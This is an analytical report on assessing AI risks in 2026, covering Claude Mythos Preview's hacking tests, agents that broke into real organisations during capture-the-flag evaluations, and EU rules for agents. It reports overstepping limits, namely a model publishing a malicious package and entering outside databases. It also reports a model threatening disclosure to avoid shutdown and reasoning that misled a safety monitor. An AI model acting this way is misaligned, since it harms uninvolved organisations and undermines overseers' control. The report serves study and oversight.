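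*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which came out on 18 November. The state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its successors. Companies would also have to report more kinds of incident. At present, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone.

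Independent testers could repeat a developer's evaluations, which would partly address the complaint about reproducibility. Common standards would also make results comparable between companies, so someone might be able to add up the risks. But the state would then have to decide how small the chance of killing more than 50 people must be before a company may release a model, a decision that SB 53 leaves to each developer.

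## Claude Mythos Preview: a hazard found by testing capabilities

In April 2026 Anthropic kept a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale because its testers had found that the model could attack widely used software. SB 53 would have allowed a release as long as Anthropic published a report. Anthropic's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks did not require the restriction either, according to the *System Card* (2026), its test report of 7 April. Under that policy Anthropic assessed the catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their developers' intentions, and AI that speeds up research, and judged them to be low. The computer security tests that led to the restriction were separate from this assessment.

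### What the tests found

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of the model on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. Standard security tests were too easy for it. Anthropic ran 35 problems from Cybench, a collection of hacking competition problems, ten times each, and the model solved them every time. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real programs from a description, it scored 83%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

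A developer that stopped there would have seen a moderate improvement. The gap was far larger when researchers measured how well the models could write an "exploit", a program that uses a flaw to make software do something its makers never allowed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The researchers also ran both models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Mythos Preview gained full control of ten programs that had all the latest security fixes, while Opus 4.6 never gained full control of any program.

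People didn't need much skill to get these results. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. A search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw along with several dozen other findings.

The Firefox test was easier than a real attack because it left out some of the browser's defences. In a formal version with 250 trials, almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had already fixed.

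The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. AISI doesn't sell the model, so its results are good evidence that the improvement was real. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

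### An ability nobody planned

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which made the model better at repairing software as well as attacking it. If they are right, this is an emergent hazard, meaning a danger from an ability that nobody designed.

That may be only partly true. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes work to make an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, better at finding and fixing flaws, while avoiding improvements that clearly favour attackers. If Mythos Preview benefited from that work, Anthropic had planned some of the model's skill at finding flaws, though not its skill at exploiting them. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), the commentator Beren suspects that deliberate training explains most of the jump. Outsiders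 can't settle this without Anthropic's training records.

It makes little difference to the owners of vulnerable software whether a model learned to find flaws by design or as a by-product, because an attacker can use the skill in the same way. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find flaws and which scored 84.5% on CyberGym.

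The origin of a skill matters more to the people who decide what to test. A company that trains a model in a skill knows it should measure that skill. If nobody planned the skill, the company has to predict it. This is often possible, just as a town that approves 5,000 new houses can predict a traffic jam it didn't plan.

Anthropic could partly foresee this hazard. In October 2025, it wrote that its models' hacking skills were by-products of making them generally useful. In February 2026, it reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source code without special instructions (Axios, *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026). Anthropic later wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview continued a long-term trend.

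The speed of progress was harder to predict. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this time was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied yearly growth from just under threefold to nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

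Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting flaws was the biggest surprise. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The research group Epoch AI later combined about fifteen security tests, most of them about exploits, into one index. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Extending that trend would have predicted this level of skill in about November 2026.

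So it was possible to forecast that models would become dangerously good at hacking, but not that one would do so in April. A developer can schedule the right test for a hazard like this and repeat it often. An ability that no trend points to is much harder to find. Mythos Preview's hacking ability was not of that kind, because Anthropic had tracked hacking skills for years and the EU Code of Practice already listed cyber offence among its four compulsory risks.

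### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Its terms limited the partners to cybersecurity work. Automated monitors watched for misuse but did not block requests, because defenders and attackers make many of the same requests.

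These terms limited a general-purpose model to one purpose and a known list of users, which made it much easier for each partner to assess. Anthropic had used its test results to decide who could have the model, and each partner could then judge its own use. JPMorganChase's security chief said the bank would take a "rigorous, independent approach" to deciding how to proceed, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

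Anthropic's update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious in open-source software, and found that about 91% were real and 62% were serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed only 75.

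In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found this suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic had already answered part of this objection. Maintainers normally have 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and most of that time was still left. Some maintainers had also asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Publishing details of unrepaired flaws would help attackers, but withholding them means that outsiders have to take the total of 10,000 largely on trust.

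The restriction could give defenders only limited time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that recent models that anyone can download match the leading restricted models of four to seven months earlier. Z.ai announced its model four months after Mythos Preview and planned to release it for download two weeks later. In June, Anthropic (2026) released a successor to Mythos Preview in two forms. The one for general use, Claude Fable 5, has safeguards that block high-risk work in cybersecurity and biology. In October, Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals.

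### The same model on a bank's form

Suppose that Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview as an ordinary coding assistant without testing its hacking skills, and that on 6 April a bank had assessed it for use by the bank's 3,000 programmers.

| Question | What the bank's assessor might write |
|---|---|
| What is the use? | Write, test and repair the bank's own software |
| Who is affected? | The programmers, and customers whose money and data depend on the software |
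| What could go wrong? | A security hole in the payment system; a leak of code or customer data; deletion of a live database; a dishonest employee looking for a way into the bank's accounts |
| How likely, how severe? | Repeat 500 old programming jobs with the assistant and count the serious flaws |
| Which safeguards? | A second programmer approves every change; no customer data in requests; no access to live systems; a record of all requests |
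| When to review? | Every six months, and whenever the provider changes the model |

This is a good assessment because it names a use, the people affected are easy to identify, and the bank can measure the most important risk. If programmers left serious flaws in 20 of the 500 jobs and the assistant left them in only five, the assessor would reasonably recommend buying the assistant.

But the assistant does well on this test because it understands how software fails, and the same understanding lets it attack other people's software. A more capable model therefore looks safer on the bank's form. The only kind of attack the form includes is one by a dishonest employee, because that would harm the bank and its customers.

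The bank's assessment doesn't include the danger to everyone else because, like an epidemic in the employment office's case, that danger isn't a consequence of the purchase. If a criminal uses the same model to break into a hospital, the bank's programmers played no part. The bank's security department may well worry that criminals will use such models against the bank, but that risk belongs in its general security plan because it exists whichever assistant the bank buys.

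A bank could afford the $20,000 that Anthropic spent searching OpenBSD, and it has security experts who could interpret the results. But it has no reason to find out whether its coding assistant can break into an operating system it may not even use. If a programmer at the bank tried it anyway and succeeded, the form would have no place to record the result and would not name anyone outside the bank to send it to.

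A model's developers have the reason and the access to run such a test once, for everyone. Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest example so far of a model with a hazard that its testers found but that a competent assessor of a defined use would have missed.

### From capability to harm

How much harm a general release would have caused depends on facts outside the model, such as who gets access and how quickly people install security fixes. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety is not a model property.

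Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June on the two skills an attacker needs. It found a clear leap in exploiting flaws but an uncertain one in finding them. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it, or 3.6 times as high, in May. This rise doesn't prove that the model was much better at finding flaws, because Project Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching. If the organisations also searched 3.6 times as much, an older model might have found just as many.

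Individual projects have had mixed results. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. In curl, a heavily checked library for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's developers had already used other AI tools, and its lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main practical advantages in finding flaws may be fewer false alarms and better identification of serious flaws.

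This casts doubt on some of the publicity around the model more than on the case for restricting it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, and Epoch AI found a large advance in that ability. Epoch AI concludes that if access were wide, people would probably have to install fixes much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. Nobody can test that prediction, because the restriction prevented a general release.

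A biology experiment gives a stronger reason not to treat a test score as harm. AI models had outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, so *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they could help beginners in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little experience attempted tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters.

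Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Forecasters had expected 27% and 12%, respectively. AI models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A biological risk assessment based only on the written tests would have overestimated how much these models helped beginners.

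The experiment was too small to rule out that AI helps. So few people finished that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. If AI had doubled the odds of success, an experiment of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. People with AI tended to get further through the steps. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models date from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

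The gap between a test and real harm is probably narrower for hacking than for biology. Someone who gets a correct answer about growing cells must still grow them, and may have no laboratory experience. An exploit that works on a fully updated program in a test can work on the same program elsewhere, although the owner may have other defences. Assessors should therefore give more weight to Anthropic's exploit tests than to a high score on a virology exam.

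### What capability tests miss

Testers can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. In its first round of tests, AISI found that Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment. A later version completed it in three of ten attempts, and the success rate for the simulated attack on a company network rose from three in ten to six in ten. AISI also expects scores to rise if testers let the model work for longer. A model that lacks an ability cannot cause harm that depends on that ability, whatever its use, but AISI's finding of inability did not hold for a later version of the same model.

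Testers are also running out of difficult tests. AISI's set of shorter tasks includes six that would take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. This shows that the model is very capable, but not where its ability ends. Anthropic says its judgements increasingly rest on opinion, such as reports from staff who use the model. Late in its evaluation, it also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities, and it said it was not confident that it had found every such problem.

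The choice of test matters as much as its difficulty. CyberGym results suggested moderate progress, while the Firefox test showed a dramatic change because it replicated a task that an attacker would want done. Even a good capability evaluation therefore requires someone to imagine how the model could be used, usually to commit a crime.

Testers may never look for a hazard that nobody has imagined. Suppose a model became so good at recognising people from their writing style that an employer could use it to identify an anonymous whistleblower. Tests for weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation might miss this ability. A newspaper assessing the same model for its letters page could notice it within a day, because protecting anonymous sources is part of its job. Even a well-chosen test can create a danger, as happened later in 2026 when AI models entered outside companies' systems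 during security tests.

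## AI agents that entered outside systems during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests, 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations it had contacted had not noticed the break-ins. In August Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January, in records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

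Anthropic was running these models in capability evaluations, like those that revealed what Claude Mythos Preview could do, and no customer was using them. Such a test is itself a use of the model, with a purpose and a setting, so someone could have written an impact assessment for it.

### The exercise and the open connection

All four break-ins happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which testers invent a company, hide secret information (the flag) on one of its machines, and tell the model to break in and find it by any method. Irregular, a firm that tests models for Anthropic, built the exercises. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's products, because Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do.

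Anthropic told each model in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but did not say which systems were off limits. The models did have internet access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says neither company knew about it until July. Checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the runs live, would have helped expose the problem sooner.

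Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, describes what each model did.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | Whom the model reached | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | An outside organisation, including one person's details | The model used up its computing allowance |
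| Claude Opus 4.7 | The invented company had almost the same name as a real one | The real company's user database, in four separate runs | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Login details inside the exercise gave access to the real internet | 15 outside systems, and one security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | One company, after a scan of about 9,000 possible targets | The model recognised the company as real and stopped |

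Mythos 5 went the furthest. It read in the exercise that the fictional company's staff regularly installed a particular package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No such package existed, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", then concluded that the internet was simulated. It needed an email address to open an account, and tried to get money for a phone number before it found a free email service. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 systems had installed it, and one had leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's live database.

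### The form someone could have filled in

Anthropic has not published an impact assessment of these exercises. In July it wrote that a test environment containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". An assessor who believed such an environment was low-risk might have written the following.

| Question | Answer before the tests |
|---|---|
| What is the use? | To measure the model's hacking skills before release |
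| What is the setting? | A simulated network with no internet access |
| Who is affected? | Nobody; the company and its staff are invented |
| What could go wrong? | The test is too easy or too hard, and Anthropic misjudges the model |
| Which safeguards? | The sealed environment |

The first answer was true, but the second was false from the start, and the fourth and fifth relied on it. The third was accurate before anyone started a run, because the exercise did not yet involve any real person or company, but it became false when a model acted.

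If the setting had been corrected to "a simulated network with an open internet connection", the assessor would have known that outsiders could be affected, but in most cases not which ones. The exception is the company that Opus 4.7 attacked, since a quick search for the invented name would probably have found the real one. Mythos 5 did not select the security company as a target. That company was affected because its scanner automatically installed new packages to check them for malware. The research model reached its victim after its own target disappeared and it searched for another.

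Unlike the people in photographs whom Grok's image editor put at risk, the parties affected here had nothing in common except that an agent could reach them. They became affected parties one after another through the agent's actions, during runs that lasted 10 to 34 hours.

Trial runs would probably not have revealed the danger either. The first search found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If such runs were spread evenly, an assessor who watched 1,000 of them would have had only about a 4% chance of seeing a break-in. But four of the six came from the same exercise, the one with the real company's name, so checking how each exercise was built would have been more efficient.

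### A wrong assumption about the setting

The assessor could have exposed the open connection by asking who had checked that the environment was sealed, when they had done so, and what else would stop the model if they were wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single safeguard, the configuration of the environment.

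Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated, and to have the model try to escape it under close supervision. Testers should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model whose target is offline often looks for another way to finish. Instructions should tell the model not to do something, as in "You should not access the internet", rather than say that it has no access. If someone has left the connection open, the instruction still applies, but a model that was told it had no access has a reason to treat everything it finds as part of the test.

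An ordinary assessment form could record all of this under the description of the setting. Similarly, McKerchar of the security firm Sophos argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that the break-ins were mainly a failure of containment, which long-established security practice can address. Anthropic agrees that they would not have happened in a properly isolated environment.

However, containment failures do not fully explain these incidents. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, which an assessor could have missed even after checking the isolation carefully. In a separate test that the UK's AISI reported on 4 August, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a mistake about the connection does not explain the series of unauthorised actions it took.

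### What the models did once the assumption failed

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a fault in the models' values or judgement. It thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September Anthropic had changed its mind, and it regretted making strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. It now faults the models for biased reasoning, meaning that they read evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and for recklessness, meaning that they were willing to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

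The evidence comes largely from experiments on the records. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from its run, without the rest of the record, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers also added stronger signs that the internet was real and reran the model from the point where it was choosing its plan. It then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. But when the output stated outright that the registry was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

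Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote that the company was real but treated it as a participant in the exercise. More proof that the company was real therefore didn't change how often the model acted against it, which was in about two thirds of reruns. A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read information. A firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

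The research model behaved best because it stopped on its own, but that may have been luck. It stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point. When researchers told it that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it always gave up soon after losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but the command didn't work. A working way to quit might have prevented both break-ins.

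The models' conduct therefore depended partly on the setting, and an assessor could have asked for clear limits and a way out. But an assessor could not tell from the description "a test of hacking skills" that one model would explain away evidence or that another would mistake access for permission. The answers on the form would be the same for every model, even though models respond differently to the same situation. When Anthropic replayed the moment at which Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the package, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time and a newer model, Claude Opus 5, held back every time. But Opus 5 almost never held back when replaying the point where the research model turned to neighbouring systems, so a good result in one situation does not show how a model will behave in another.

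### Why tests of the model missed it too

Before release, Anthropic had tested the models' conduct as well as their skills, and those tests gave no warning of anything this serious. It had never tried a security exercise that looked partly simulated and partly real and could not be solved within its limits. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks and was rewarded for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because staff found it much more usable and the tests showed only a small difference in conduct. It is now reasonably confident that leaving out the practice was a mistake.

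Anthropic has since built simulations of the incidents. In the one based on the capture-the-flag exercises, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures don't predict how often the models would do harm in normal use, because the program that runs the simulation is designed to provoke bad behaviour. The models also did harm only in runs where they wrote that the situation was somehow fake, which was true.

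Another set of tests gave models ordinary software and data tasks that they could not finish without trying to get past the limits of their environment. Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Some models therefore try to get past limits in ordinary work as well as in hacking exercises, and a company choosing a coding assistant would have good reason to ask about this.

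Biased reasoning can also weaken the safeguards an assessor might rely on. Anthropic uses an AI monitor to check records after a run for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably catch this behaviour.

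Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models, and the company's researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate all four incidents with access to staff and records.

### Other companies and the European Commission

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026).

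Officials quoted by Euronext said OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission sent its first information requests under the AI Act to more than 30 AI companies. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient. According to Uuk, the Commission's further questions about the incidents, which a spokesperson described in November, also covered what the two companies had changed in their security and safety practices.

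It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such tests, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers think this puts testing out of the Commission's reach. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks, including those that arise from development. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December or January. People familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. If the Commission takes that view and the courts uphold it, developers will have to assess the risks of their own safety tests,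 including the risk to organisations not involved in them.

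## Assessing AI agents by their actions instead of their purpose

A few months before Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into outside organisations, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposed that an agent's assessment begin instead with an inventory of its external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it can affect.

### Project Vend

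An assessor can know an agent's purpose clearly and still be able to predict little of what it will do. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with Project Vend, a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine. Claude found suppliers for speciality drinks and adjusted its stock to what the staff liked, but it lost money over the month. It sold novelty metal cubes for less than they had cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. At one point it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

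Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent acting as "CEO". The results improved substantially in Anthropic's own offices. At the headquarters of *The Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish for the machine. These were 2025 models, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current agent would run a shop. But they show that the same agent with the same purpose can behave very differently with different people.

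An ordinary impact assessment of the vending machine would have been easy to write, because the machine's purpose was to sell snacks at a profit in one office and the people affected worked there. The assessor would probably have correctly recorded a small financial risk, but would have had no reason to anticipate the fish. A list of Claude's actions would have been more useful. Claude could set prices, order goods and send messages, so an assessor could have proposed banning sales below cost, restricting orders to an approved list and capping weekly spending. Those limits would have stopped the cubes, the free console and the fish without anyone having to predict them. They would not have stopped Claude's promise about the blazer, because they covered only sales, orders and spending, and the promise was a message.

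Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act regulates "artefacts", meaning distinct models and systems whose risks regulators can identify in advance. An agent's risks, however, depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions. Giving an agent access to a bank account can make it more dangerous without changing its intended purpose or the computation used to train it, which are the main triggers for the Act's stricter duties. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate. This requirement works for credit scoring, but an agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy, so there may be no single correct answer to compare its decisions with.

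California and New York impose their main duties on large developers. This avoids some of these problems but can miss a capable agent from a small company. Gardhouse and colleagues want agent rules to focus more on tools, permissions and interfaces, and to draw on contract law, tort law and financial regulation.

### The inventory

Nannini and colleagues propose that a provider check whether each of an agent's tools processes personal data, works with a connected device such as a smart meter, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector such as medicine or finance. The answers show which laws apply. The provider would also list the people whose rights the agent can affect, including those who never use it, such as someone who receives an email it has written.

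The paper sorts common agents into nine categories.

| Category | Typical action | What the action can bring into play |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Look up an order and refund it | Data protection law; high-risk rules if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Rank candidates | High-risk rules |
| Coding | Write, test and deploy software | Cybersecurity rules for digital products |
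| Finance and accounting | Check an invoice and trigger payment | Data protection law; high-risk rules if it judges creditworthiness |
| Sales and marketing | Write to potential customers, publish posts | Data protection law, platform rules, labelling of AI content |
| Research | Search the web and summarise documents | Copyright law |
| IT operations | Restart or repair a service | High-risk rules if it runs critical infrastructure |
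| Healthcare | Suggest a diagnosis | Medical device law and high-risk rules |
| Personal assistant | Draft replies, book travel | Data protection law and the confidentiality of communications |

Most of these agents are language models that can call tools, so their basic design does little to distinguish them legally. Under the AI Act, an agent that ranks job candidates must meet all the high-risk requirements, while one that summarises meeting notes has to meet far fewer.

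An inventory is also short. An agent with ten tools needs only ten entries, but it could use those tools in 100 million different sequences over eight steps, too many to test. Each entry also helps identify a safeguard. An agent that summarises email needs to read the inbox but not to send or delete anything, so its mailbox access should be read-only. Nannini and colleagues argue that a written instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may not follow it.

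But an inventory can include only the connections someone knows about. In the 2026 test incidents, neither Anthropic nor its contractor knew about the internet connection. An entry such as "read and send email" also covers very different actions, because an agent can use the same tools to arrange a meeting or make a threat. Gardhouse and colleagues describe another Anthropic experiment, in which Claude worked in a simulated company and learned from emails that managers planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan.

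### The dilemma for general platforms

A company that sells a general agent platform cannot complete the inventory, because its customers choose the tools and the tasks. Nannini and colleagues say that the company, like a seller of general chatbots, must either meet the strictest rules that any foreseeable use would trigger or exclude uses such as hiring, credit and healthcare. They want the exclusion to be technical as well as contractual, because customers could easily build a hiring agent on the platform despite a contract forbidding it.

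Technical restrictions cannot easily rule out specific uses of an office assistant. The company can refuse to connect the assistant to recruitment software, but applicants also send CVs by email, and an assistant that can read email can read those CVs.

Exclusion can also leave customers without help. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the original provider must help a customer who turns its system into a high-risk one by supplying documentation, describing known weaknesses and giving access for testing. This duty does not apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in that way. A customer who ignores the restriction therefore has to assess a high-risk use with less information than a customer whose provider did not prohibit it.

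### Labelling actions as they happen

Since nobody can list everything a general agent will do, Nannini and colleagues also outline a way to classify its actions while it works. Their scheme has four levels, illustrated here with hiring:

- **Domain:** human resources.
- **Process:** recruitment.
- **Decision type:** choosing whom to interview.
- **Action:** sending one applicant an invitation at 9.12 on Monday.

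Each level inherits labels from the one above, such as the laws that apply, the risk rating and the person responsible, but can override them. For example, an employer might decide that acknowledging a job application needs no approval, even though it is part of recruitment. When the agent proposes an action, software matches it to a place in the scheme and adds live information, such as how confident the model is, whether the input is unusual and whom the action affects. The result determines whether a person should approve the action beforehand, watch it as it happens or review it later.

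The same type of action can then get different treatment on different days. Nannini and colleagues consider it too coarse to require human approval for all financial actions, because that treats a small routine payment like a large transfer that only just passes a sanctions check.

The paper is legal research and reports no test of the scheme. It found no suitable product on the market in April 2026. Existing tools could block a forbidden action, but none could identify who in an organisation had the authority to approve a particular action and record that person's decision.

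### "Sort out the applicants"

The hypothetical employer has given its AI office assistant access to email, calendars and a company payment card. A marketing manager with forty job applications in the inbox types "sort out the applicants", and the assistant makes a plan. For each step of the plan, the last column of the table shows how the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems would probably treat a tool built for that step alone.

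| Step | Action | Who is affected | A tool for this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | File the forty CVs by date | The applicants and their referees | Exempt |
| 2 | Acknowledge every application | The applicants | Exempt |
| 3 | Choose the best five | All forty, above all the 35 left out | High-risk |
| 4 | Search the web for the five and flag any problems | The five, and people who appear with them online | High-risk |
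| 5 | Invite the five and arrange times | The five and the interviewers | Exempt if it only arranges times |
| 6 | Buy one of them a train ticket | That applicant | Not a hiring decision |
| 7 | Reject the other 35 | The 35 | Carries out the choice made in step 3 |

Under the draft guidelines, recruitment begins with the search for candidates and lasts until someone signs a contract, so the assistant is involved in hiring from the first step. The applicants and their referees become affected persons as soon as the assistant reads their details. At step 3, it begins to influence who gets the job.

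Step 3 is also the hardest to detect. Nannini and colleagues list ranking among a recruitment agent's actions, but the model doesn't need a separate tool to choose five people from forty. It can do this while writing its plan, and the employer's records might show only that the assistant read forty emails and then searched for five names. A check that runs when the assistant uses a tool would therefore come one step after the choice, though still before anyone receives an invitation or a rejection.

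If the check works, it identifies the emails as job applications and classifies the planned invitations as "choosing whom to interview". Because the employer has approved the assistant for correspondence but not for hiring, the check holds the invitations and rejections and alerts the recruitment department. The assistant can still send the acknowledgements. Nannini and colleagues would suspend only actions that depend on the one awaiting approval, because suspending more would tempt organisations to supervise less.

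The check cannot show whether the choice was fair. If half of the forty are women and all are equally qualified, picking five names at random would produce a list with at most one woman about 17% of the time, so one shortlist proves very little. The employer tested its ranking tool on a year's applications, but nobody has done the same with the assistant. The check would be most useful if it sent the manager to the corrected ranking tool, which has been assessed.

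Hiring requests are also hard to recognise, because a request that mentions "applicants" might be about people who want a parking permit. Suppose one in a thousand of the employer's 4.4 million requests a year concerns hiring, and the check recognises 95% of these but wrongly stops 1% of all other requests. It would catch 4,180 hiring requests, miss 220 and wrongly stop about 44,000 other requests, or about 200 every working day. Only about one in twelve of the stopped requests would concern hiring. People who review that many false alarms may soon approve every request without reading it.

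### Several systems counted as one

A provider might try to avoid the high-risk rules by dividing the work among several agents. One could file the CVs, another compare them with the job description and a third arrange the interviews. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission tries to prevent this by treating several systems as one if they are meant to work together and materially influence a decision about a person. Parts that would be exempt on their own then lose their exemption. The draft explicitly applies this to agents that work through linked actions. Adding a human sign-off does not by itself make the combination low-risk.

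This suits an impact assessment well. Assessing the filing agent and the scheduling agent on separate forms would reveal almost nothing wrong, because the applicants lose their chance through how the steps combine.

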